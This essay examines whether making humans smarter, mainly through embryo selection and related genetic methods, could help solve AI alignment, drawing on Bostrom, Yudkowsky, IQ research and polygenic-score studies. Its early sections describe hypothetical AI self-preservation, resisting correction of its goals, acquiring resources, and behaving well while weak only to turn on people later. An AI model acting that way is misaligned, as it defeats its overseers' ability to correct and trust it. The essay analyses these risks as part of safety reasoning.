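# Can Human Intelligence Enhancement Solve the AI Alignment Problem?

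## What enhancement is meant to solve

Human intelligence enhancement is any method of making living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk want it because they expect engineers to build machines that outthink every human, believe that nobody yet knows how to make such machines safe, and hope that more intelligent humans would work out how.

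The safety problem is called alignment. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue goals that its makers, or humanity, would endorse, even when the system is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work, though authors set different thresholds. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

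### Why a very capable system could be dangerous

W. Ross Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) contains an early example of a goal that is slightly wrong. It describes a machine for solving social problems. The designer would list the conditions he wanted: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and no family living on less than £500 a year. The machine would then search for a stable organisation of society that met them. Ashby was hopeful about this prospect, but a police state that conscripts the jobless could meet all three conditions. A weak machine would probably never find that answer, or somebody would notice and amend the list. A much stronger one would search through far more arrangements, including many that meet the conditions but wreck what the designer forgot to mention.

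A machine clever enough to do this might also understand what the designer really meant, but it would not necessarily care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this idea the orthogonality thesis. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculating the digits of pi. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

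Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would feel moved to act on them. If so, great intelligence might bring good goals with it. David Hume disagreed, holding that a belief moves nobody to act without some accompanying desire. Bostrom's thesis does not require Hume to be right, because an agent might have another desire strong enough to override the moral one, or might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral truth. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls such a man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is what makes a machine powerful. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* later defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with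 essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a particular company's system is to end up with bad goals. Bostrom added that simple goals like sand-counting would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values. But he wrote this before engineers trained large models on human writing, and whether it holds for such models is a separate, disputed question.

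Why should a machine that counts sand be a threat to anyone? Here Bostrom has a second argument, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same ones. He lists five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year;
- keeping its present goals, because an agent whose goals somebody has rewritten will stop working for the old ones;
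- improving its own reasoning;
- better technology;
- more resources.

The second item is why correction might be hard. If programmers try to repair a mistake in the system's goal, the mistaken goal gives the system a reason to prevent the repair. Modest goals offer limited protection. An agent whose only goal is 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. Good conduct while a system is weak doesn't prove much either. A machine that calculates pi may cooperate with people while cooperation yields the most digits, then turn on them once it expects more digits without them.

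Bostrom qualifies this argument. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or has rivals of similar strength, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect the argument. It applies most strongly to a system that is well ahead of everyone else.

Solving alignment would also leave open who controls the AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the risk that misaligned AI overpowers humanity separately from the risk of a takeover by the humans who control it. More intelligent people could help prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but they could also use AI to take over themselves.

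### Intelligence, IQ and the far tail

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by money, stamina or permission. It includes judgement, learning and political skill as well as mathematics and engineering. It excludes kindness and conscientiousness, which matter a great deal but are different traits. Most enhancement schemes aim to raise IQ because IQ tests capture part of intelligence cheaply, and a trait nobody can measure is hard to raise. Critics worry about this focus on IQ because raising test scores without increasing wisdom might make people more able to cause trouble.

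Psychologists scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the share of people more than *k* SDs above the average is ½ erfc(*k*/√2), where erfc is the complementary error function. This share shrinks extremely fast as *k* grows.

| SDs above average | IQ | About one person in | Expected among 8 billion people |
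|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 billion (10^9) | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 780 billion (roughly 10^12) | 0.01 |

Strong enhancement, meaning a gain of about 30 IQ points or more, would move an average person to the top row of the table. Some authors aim for the bottom row. Of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived, the normal curve predicts that fewer than one would be more than seven standard deviations above the mean.

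The lower rows of the table are only rough guides. Test-makers decide what a score means by testing a sample of people, and no sample is large enough to include a one-in-a-billion person, so "IQ 205" is a label for extreme rarity that no test could confirm. The counts are also probably too high, because they assume a worldwide average of 100, and test-makers set that average in richer countries. The table still shows how quickly the number of people falls as scores rise. A project that wanted a thousand people at six standard deviations could not recruit them, because there aren't that many in the world.

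There are four broad ways to enhance human intelligence. Genetic methods would change which genes a child starts life with, by choosing among embryos or editing genes. Methods for adults would use drugs, gene therapy or other treatments to improve their thinking. A brain-computer interface would read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both, linking a person's thinking to a machine's. Whole brain emulation would simulate a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to think as that brain did. Engineers could then speed up the simulation or alter it.

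### From better tools to better people

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" was first used in an argument against improving people. Ashby saw very few adult IQ scores above 150 and none above 200, and concluded that human intellect has limits as firm as those of human muscle. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but he considered this plan misdirected because the real gain came when Watt tapped the power latent in nature. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower himself and has a thousand at his disposal. An amplifier with the same ratio would give an ordinary mind an IQ of a million.

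Ashby explained how a machine could exceed its designer by treating intelligence as selection. Anyone can generate answers at random, but picking the right one is hard. Selection can also grow in two stages. When a man chooses between two plumbers, he makes a one-bit selection. That choice leads his secretary to find the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. This was a good argument that superhuman machines are possible, but Ashby did not consider what happens if the first choice is bad.

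In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" only with the proviso that it implied no attempt to raise native human intelligence. He wanted better screens, symbols and ways of organising work, and people trained to use them. The amplified intelligence would belong to the whole system of person and equipment. To show how much equipment matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that he wrote more slowly and less precisely, and soon tired. He also thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness in his day. Those who now favour biological enhancement must believe nearly the opposite, at least about alignment. *Intelligence Amplification*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, still uses the older sense of the term, defining it as the use of information technology to extend human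 thinking.

By the 1990s the discussion had turned to human survival. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and named four ways it might arise: a computer, a network together with its users, an intimate human-computer interface, or biology. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and so be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought amplifying humans would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but on reflection he could not say that it was. One of his readers had pointed out that amplified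 individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself suspected that a machine built from scratch might be gentler than a creature whose ancestors fought with teeth and claws.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, warned above all against concluding too early that one understands AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He disagreed with Vinge about whether enhancing humans or building AI is easier. He compared improving a living human brain to enlarging a living bird, in stages, to the size of a 747 without killing it. He thought building the aeroplane was hard, but easier than enlarging the bird. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the paths in one chapter. Bostrom judged that biological enhancement could probably produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but he expected machines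 to go much further and doubted that brain implants would produce superintelligence at all.

### Three different hopes

Supporters of enhancement tend to run together three claims about AI which need quite different things to be true.

The most direct hope is that smarter researchers would solve alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt 2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), reports that this is Yudkowsky's main hope, assuming somebody first manages to delay AGI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since built a plan around it. The reasoning is that nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI, and finding new ideas takes brainpower. Engineers can study the wreckage of a faulty bridge, but Benson-Tilsen assumes that the first badly aligned AGI would kill everyone, so people would have to get the theory right beforehand. Somebody who expects people to survive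 early failures and learn from them will think raw brainpower matters less and patient experiment matters more. A practical attraction of this hope is that it might need only a few people, provided they are able enough and arrive in time.

Another claim is that enhanced humans, or humans joined to machines, would leave no dangerous gap between "us" and the AI. Elon Musk's case for merging is the best-known version. The orthogonality thesis lends this claim some support. Bostrom observes that humans form a tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An enhanced person starts inside that cluster, while a machine may start anywhere in the space. But Bostrom also cautions that an emulated brain's values could become corrupted during copying or later enhancement, and the same doubt applies to any mind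 that changes a great deal. Unlike the hope for better researchers, this claim also requires humans to keep pace with the machines for as long as the machines keep improving.

The remaining claim is that enhancement would weaken the motive to build AGI. People want AGI, tsvibt argues, largely for things human ingenuity already supplies in smaller amounts, such as cures, cheap energy, longer lives and good films. If millions of geniuses were already delivering those things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and developers would have less of an excuse to offer the public. This would take enhancement on a very large scale, with wide access, and decades of results before people noticed the benefits. It also assumes that developers are driven by a lack of clever people, when many seem to build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect machines to come sooner and cost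 less than a generation of gifted children. Vinge had already raised a harder objection in 1993. He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Even if enhancement made a country richer and cleverer, it would still have rivals and so face the same pressure.

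## How smarter researchers could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that humanity gets only one serious attempt and today's researchers cannot tell a working solution from one that merely looks right. They suggest that people somewhat smarter than Einstein might be able to tell. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

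### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky is deeply pessimistic about alignment but doesn't consider it impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that ordinary human science could overcome every difficulty on his long list, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example of an overlooked solution comes from activation functions, the small calculations that units of a neural network perform on their inputs. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes learning signals badly through many layers, even though a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works far better. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future full of similarly simple and sturdy solutions to alignment. If such solutions exist, smarter researchers could discover them. The example is weaker support than it looks, though, because researchers could try the better function on networks whose failure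 hurt nobody.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains why the first serious failure with artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be final. NASA could not send a technician to Mars to repair its Viking 1 lander, so engineers built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The mistake removed NASA's means of correcting it, as would happen if a faulty AI system became able to resist repair.

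He also describes Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody had reproduced those exact conditions on Earth. AI researchers have a similar problem. They can safely test a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they must still rely on those results once it is strong enough to do so.

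*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems have a decisive advantage over humanity, which leaves room for many attempts before it. How much researchers can learn from those attempts is disputed. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, complains in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability* that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get the critical try right with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects to learn a lot from trial and error. Yudkowsky replies that the builders of Mars Observer had earlier probes, good tests and an excellent grasp of the physics, and still lost it. This example shows that experience can be insufficient, but not how insufficient it will be for AI, which depends on whether weak systems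 go wrong in much the same ways as strong ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers are in the same position as the alchemists, who had beautiful theories but did not know how to turn lead into gold. A physicist does know how, by altering the atomic nuclei. They say that having this knowledge ought to feel different from having only a theory, but the alchemists did not feel the difference. A deluded alchemist wasted his money, whereas someone with a false theory of how to align a superintelligence might get everyone killed. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject handing the problem to an AI system, because developers have no reliable answers to train it on and no way to check its proposals, and because a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous.

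Alchemy is an awkward example, because some of the cleverest people alive believed in it. According to Quartz's *Artificial intelligence programmers are trying to turn code into intelligence*, Robert Boyle evidently thought he had found a recipe for gold. John Locke found it among Boyle's papers, wrote at once to Isaac Newton, and set about getting the materials. Newton wrote more than a million words on alchemy, according to the Washington Examiner. Yudkowsky and Soares could take this as support, since even Newton was not clever enough, but alchemy ended without anyone having to be cleverer than him. Guzey, in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, credits better techniques, better equipment and the systematic study of materials, and he thinks alignment is now changing in the same way. By 1850 a chemist of ordinary talent knew that Boyle's recipe would fail. Yudkowsky and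 Soares would answer that chemists could keep trying through generations of failed experiments.

They use general relativity to show that a great mind can sometimes succeed without failing first. Einstein worked the theory out from faint hints in the evidence, long before anyone could observe its effect on satellite clocks. This is a fair example of inferring a great deal from very little data, but Einstein did not succeed on his first try. In 1913 he published a version with the wrong equations, and for a while he defended it with an argument that the kind of equations he had originally wanted could not work. He replaced it in November 1915, encouraged that the new equations explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century. The plan needs researchers who would catch an error like the one in the 1913 version on their first try.

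That may be why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They hope such people would notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. They also hope these people would be well calibrated, meaning that their confidence would match how often they were right. Enhanced researchers would still make plenty of mistakes, but when they expected an idea to work, it would. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement one option among several and are very unsure that it would succeed. They also think solving alignment would take many enhanced researchers years or decades, with the race to superintelligence halted in the meantime.

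### How much smarter?

In his overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods, Benson-Tilsen argues that getting safely through the creation of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that are too hard for the people now alive to solve in the few decades available. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of ideas, which hiring more people of the usual kind would not fix. He therefore wants many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, a level that probably nobody alive has reached. He does not aim higher because larger changes to the process that makes humans would add needless risk.

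The two targets are hard to compare because a "step" has no defined size and we have no reliable IQ scores for Einstein or von Neumann. If they were five or six SDs above the mean and a step is one SD, Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for people at six to eight SDs, and Benson-Tilsen's figure falls in the middle of that range. But Benson-Tilsen specifies how rare the people should be, while Yudkowsky and Soares specify how they should behave. Someone could meet either target without meeting the other, for example by being at seven SDs but badly overconfident.

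Neither number is based on a measurement. Benson-Tilsen's argument would be stronger if the most able people alive had tried to solve alignment and failed, but most have never tried, since nearly all of the roughly 250,000 people with IQs above 160 work on other things. It would make sense to see what a few thousand of them could do before concluding that the problem needs people who do not yet exist.

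A commenter on the overview suggested the much lower target of raising average IQ by two SDs, since the many able people this produced could work out how to go further. A 30-point gain for everyone would indeed produce many such people, raising the share above 160 from one in 32,000 to one in 44 and the number above 190 from about eight to about 250,000. Benson-Tilsen objected mainly that this would take too long. The easy ways to raise a whole population's IQ take a generation, and even an adult who became two SDs smarter overnight would need perhaps ten years to master a new field.

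Someone seven SDs above the mean in IQ would not necessarily be as far above it in other traits. Benson-Tilsen wants philosophical ability, creativity, taste, wisdom and judgement, and he treats IQ as a very imperfect but sufficient stand-in for problem-solving ability. If one of these traits has a correlation of *r* with IQ, and enhancement doesn't change that relationship, raising IQ by *d* SDs raises the trait by *r* × *d* SDs on average. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, a person seven SDs above the mean in IQ would on average be 3.5 SDs above it in the other trait, a level that about one person in 4,300 already reaches.

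### Does extra ability keep paying at the top?

Aiming so high makes sense only if greater intelligence keeps mattering at the highest levels. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. By the age of 13, the children took the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds. The test is difficult enough at that age to distinguish the extraordinary from the very bright.

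*Intellectual Precocity* (2021), by Lubinski and Benbow, who run the study, reports on more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability. Lubinski and Benbow sorted the participants into quarters by score and looked at their lives more than 25 years later. The top quarter had done better than the bottom quarter in doctorates, publications, patents and income. For example, 10.5% of the top quarter had incomes in the national top 5%, against 4.8% of the bottom quarter. These differences are less surprising given that the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability. To test whether the abler children had simply gone to better universities, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared people with similar qualifications, and the advantage remained.

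Researchers have also followed children in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, nearly all with estimated IQs above 160. One group of 320 came from SMPY and another of 259 from a similar programme at Duke University.

| Achievement | SMPY group | Duke group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | under 2% of the population |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | 1% of the population |
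| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% of people in the top 1% for mathematics |

The last comparison comes from *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014), which covers 1,650 people. The Duke group did only slightly better than they did, but the comparison is rough because the 1,650 had about ten more years to win tenure.

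Even so, over 90% of the one-in-10,000 children did not get tenure at a research university. One became a professional poker player and another put on 500 musical productions. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson et al., 2010) found that interests and preferences about how to live affect careers even among the most gifted. A programme that produced a thousand geniuses would therefore probably yield far fewer than a thousand alignment researchers. The kind of ability people have is also linked to the field they work in. Among 160 SMPY participants who had published or patented something by age 48, mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the field of that work, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Raising only a single overall score would give little control over the kind of thinker produced.

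Intelligence also doesn't explain everything the SAT predicts. Borghans (2016) showed that achievement tests generally predict life outcomes better than purer intelligence tests do, because they also pick up personality. A 12-year-old who does well on an exam meant for 17-year-olds is probably curious and persistent as well as clever. Raising intelligence without raising persistence might therefore help less than the SMPY figures suggest.

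Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a plateau in the wider population. They analysed four representative British and American studies with 48,558 participants and found no level beyond which higher scores stopped being useful. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only an extra 0.1% of the variation in outcomes on average. But a sample of that size should contain only one or two people above IQ 160, so we can learn very little from it about people in that range.

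*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used army test scores for 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability stopped rising above a salary of €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found instead that ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale. Terviö could not explain the difference.

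The Swedish result matters less for enhancement than it first appears, because it measures how clever high earners are rather than what clever people achieve. Well-connected men of modest ability could hold a country's best-paid jobs while its ablest people did excellent science on ordinary salaries. Terviö also looked at earnings by level of ability and found that average earnings rose across the whole range. He cites a more relevant finding that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, against less than 1% of those below the median.

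Achievement seems to keep rising with ability up to about four SDs above the mean, which is as far as anyone has useful data. Any claim about seven SDs is an extrapolation. The studies also count patents, degrees and salaries, which thousands of people earn every year, so they can't measure the chance that someone will solve a particular problem that no one else has solved.

### Does ability protect against self-serving reasoning?

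Yudkowsky and Soares need researchers who can catch their own errors, and the evidence on this is much less encouraging. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak study myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Stanovich and West told other students the same thing about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students of above-average ability were just as biased as the rest.

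The researchers found the same thing when they compared students' opinions on 15 policy questions with the students' own circumstances and loyalties. The more able half did not show less bias on any of the 15. Stanovich's group writes in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* that several other errors, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, are also largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question and so gets no hint of what the experimenter is testing.

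Intelligence seems to help people set a belief aside when told to, without helping them much to notice that they should. One test of this uses arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as that all things people smoke are good for the health, people smoke cigarettes, and therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises. More intelligent people do better on such arguments when the instructions tell them to ignore what they believe and judge only the logic. This weakens the hope that enhanced researchers would spot their own rationalisations, but it is more encouraging for a research institute that appoints people to attack each proposal, since its members would get the warning from outside.

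Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, went further and argued that ability can worsen bias. They showed 1,111 American adults a small, easily misread table of figures about either a skin cream or crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. On gun control, both political camps did better when the correct answer supported their side, and the gap was widest among those best with numbers. But a large replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), with the analysis fixed in advance, did not find good evidence for this pattern. People still favoured their own side, but the bias did not grow steadily with skill. Where skill mattered at all, the bias appeared only among the most skilled. The evidence that ability worsens bias is therefore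 weak, though there is better evidence that it offers little protection.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but he thinks they find it harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Few people jump off a roof believing they can fly. People would also recoil from a needle if they knew it had just been in someone with HIV, even though viruses are invisible, because they understand infection well enough to picture what would happen. He expects smarter people to find the danger from AI just as vivid. He may be right, but people fear the needle because scientists worked out how infection spreads and taught everyone else, and nobody has an equally solid theory of alignment to teach.

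The subjects in all the bias experiments were students or ordinary adults, so the results might not hold for people six or seven SDs above the mean in intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are betting that they won't, but the trend within the normal range doesn't support that bet.

### More capable but not wiser

Critics of enhancement often say that the world has enough cleverness but too little good sense. Von Neumann, one of the two men Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, may have had the fastest mind of his century. Yet early in the Cold War he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which most people are now glad did not happen.

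Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding and often on groundwork by unusually insightful people. He sees no clear limit to how well people could do these things, so he expects more brainpower to help.

Benson-Tilsen is right about much of judgement. Forecasting what a rival government will do, or noticing a consideration that everyone else has missed, takes hard thinking that an abler person should do better. But his reply doesn't account for motive, since a researcher may see that a project is reckless and continue because of the salary or the fame. It also doesn't account for the evidence on myside bias. Treating both sides of a question fairly is the kind of thinking skill he expects intelligence to improve, but within the normal range of intelligence it barely improves.

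The sensible response is to choose people for more than their intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want to start with candidates who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them gradually, and put a well-designed institution around them. They also argue in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* that humans have some chance of telling who is really kind. This advice is easier to apply to adult volunteers, who have decades of conduct to examine, than to embryos, which have none. A genetically enhanced child would already have the intelligence by the time he had shown what sort of person he is.

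### What talent could and could not solve

Some parts of alignment look like problems on which exceptional people have made a difference before. Researchers don't yet know in general how training gives a system its goals, how to read those goals from its internal workings, or when good behaviour in a weak system will carry over to a strong one. They also lack a precise account of what it would mean for an AI system to do what humanity would endorse. One person with the right idea could make a lot of progress on any of these questions.

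Much depends on whether other people can check the idea. In mathematics, checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a genius can convince less able colleagues. A philosophical argument about what a superintelligence will want may be nearly as hard to check as to invent. If so, governments would have to trust the enhanced researchers, much as they would have to trust an AI system that claimed to have solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is less severe with humans because people can usually follow each other's reasoning. That is plausible for someone slightly smarter than Einstein, but less so for someone whose intelligence is rarer than one in a trillion.

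Other questions need experiments. Researchers have to run a particular system to find out how it behaves under pressure. Smarter researchers would choose better experiments and waste fewer, but they would still need computers, time and access to the systems.

Even a correct theory of alignment would not prevent some failures. A company might know how to align its system and skip the work because a rival is close behind, or because its chief executive wants power. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people could also design better treaties, professional rules and social norms. No doubt they could, but governments would still have to sign the treaties and enforce them even when that is expensive. Smarter people might also clear up the confusion behind some disagreements about what people want from AI, but other disagreements would remain because people want different things.

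## How far genetic enhancement could raise intelligence

Parents can already pay a company to rank their IVF embryos by predicted intelligence. Choosing the highest-ranked of ten embryos would probably raise a child's IQ by three to seven points. Nobody can yet produce the 30 points that count as strong enhancement, let alone the 105 that Benson-Tilsen's target requires. Several methods could in theory produce gains that large, and nearly all rely on the same kind of genetic prediction as embryo ranking.

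### What a polygenic score measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Twin studies of adult IQ usually give estimates between 50% and 80%.

Heritability describes variation among people under present conditions, and it can change when schools or diets change. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nucleus Genomics, an American company that scores embryos, put up banners in the New York subway declaring "IQ is 50% genetic". This doesn't mean that half of a person's intelligence came from their genes, or that a clinic could change half of a child's, though a passenger might easily read it that way.

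To find the DNA involved, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They test a very large number of positions at which people's DNA commonly differs, checking at each one whether people with one variant score higher on average than people with the other. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical variant's effect on a complex trait at less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ would be 0.15 points. These small effects add up. A typical height variant changes height by about a millimetre, but a prediction that combines about 12,000 of them has a standard deviation of about four centimetres.

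This combined prediction is called a polygenic score. To calculate it, researchers multiply the number of copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) by the estimated effect of one copy, then add up the results for all the variants.

A genetic variant can be associated with high intelligence without causing it. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so the variant may just be near another one that affects intelligence. It may also be common in a region with good schools, or it may have helped the parents, who then gave their child a better home. Siblings provide a good test because they share parents and usually a home, and chance determines which of the parents' variants each one inherits. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to be more intelligent, the score reflects some effect of the child's own DNA.

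In *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, Lin, Plomin and colleagues note that published polygenic scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But they also note that cognitive and educational traits show the strongest family-level effects, which a clinic cannot use to choose between embryos from the same family.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

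Embryo selection adds one step to ordinary IVF. Doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collect and fertilise them. After five or six days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each surviving embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. The company calculates the scores, and the doctors transfer the embryo with the highest one. If it fails to implant, they transfer the one with the next-highest score.

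The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking one of the embryos at random, is

*i*(*n*) × *r* × 15 / √2

where *n* is the number of embryos and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. The term *i*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal curve, or in other words how far above average the best of *n* usually falls, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The 15 converts the answer to IQ points. The √2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers. The lottery that decides which half of each parent's DNA a child gets produces only half of the genetic variance in the population, so the spread of scores among siblings is smaller by a factor of √2.

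With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 15 / √2, or about 4.9 points. This holds only under some generous assumptions:

- all ten embryos are healthy, and the one with the best score becomes a child;
- the score works as well among siblings as among strangers;
- the score works as well for these parents' ancestry as for the people in the original study;
- the parents are no more alike genetically than two people picked at random, since similar parents have less varied children;
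- scores follow a normal curve, and IQ rises with them in a straight line.

The first assumption is the most obviously wrong. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, writes in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score of 2016 should have added about three IQ points. When Branwen modelled the losses in two groups of real patients, the expected gain fell to 0.4 points in one and 0.7 in the other.

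In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues also estimated a small average gain, about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They checked their method on the grown children of large families. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, later estimated the gain by simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He got about 3.5 points from ten embryos with the polygenic score then available, and 6 with the best score he thought possible. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

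Choosing from more embryos would not help much. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, puts the gain at 6 IQ points with ten embryos, 10.5 with a hundred and only 11.5 with two hundred. The gain grows slowly because the best of a hundred embryos is usually only slightly better than the best of ten.

### The scores of 2025 and 2026

Companies have since produced stronger scores. Herasight, which sells embryo screening, reported in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* that its score explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test (a correlation of about 0.41) in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It also tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests, estimated the association with general ability within families at about 0.45. These are the company's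 own results, and it keeps secret how it built the score. But it described its testing methods and repeated the analysis with a score built from public data, so outsiders can check a good part of the work.

Nucleus made a bigger claim in September 2026, announcing that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", Freedom Bunker reports. According to the company's white paper, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. Gusev had already objected to comparing the top embryo with the bottom one, because nobody faces that choice.

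The 7 points follow from the formula if the rest of the white paper is right. The paper reports that the score explains about 19% of the variance in underlying ability between siblings, after adjusting for the test's reliability. This implies a correlation of 0.44, and 1.54 × 0.44 × 15 / √2 is 7.2. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability and not about luck on a short quiz, but the result depends on estimating the reliability correctly. The adjustment may also explain much of the difference between the 19% and the 14% that Gusev gave as the ceiling.

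Scores based on common variants seem to have little room left to improve. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the variance in ability that common variants cause. If that 62% is 19% of the total variance in ability, a score that captured all the variance from common variants would explain 31% of the total, and using it to select the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 IQ points.

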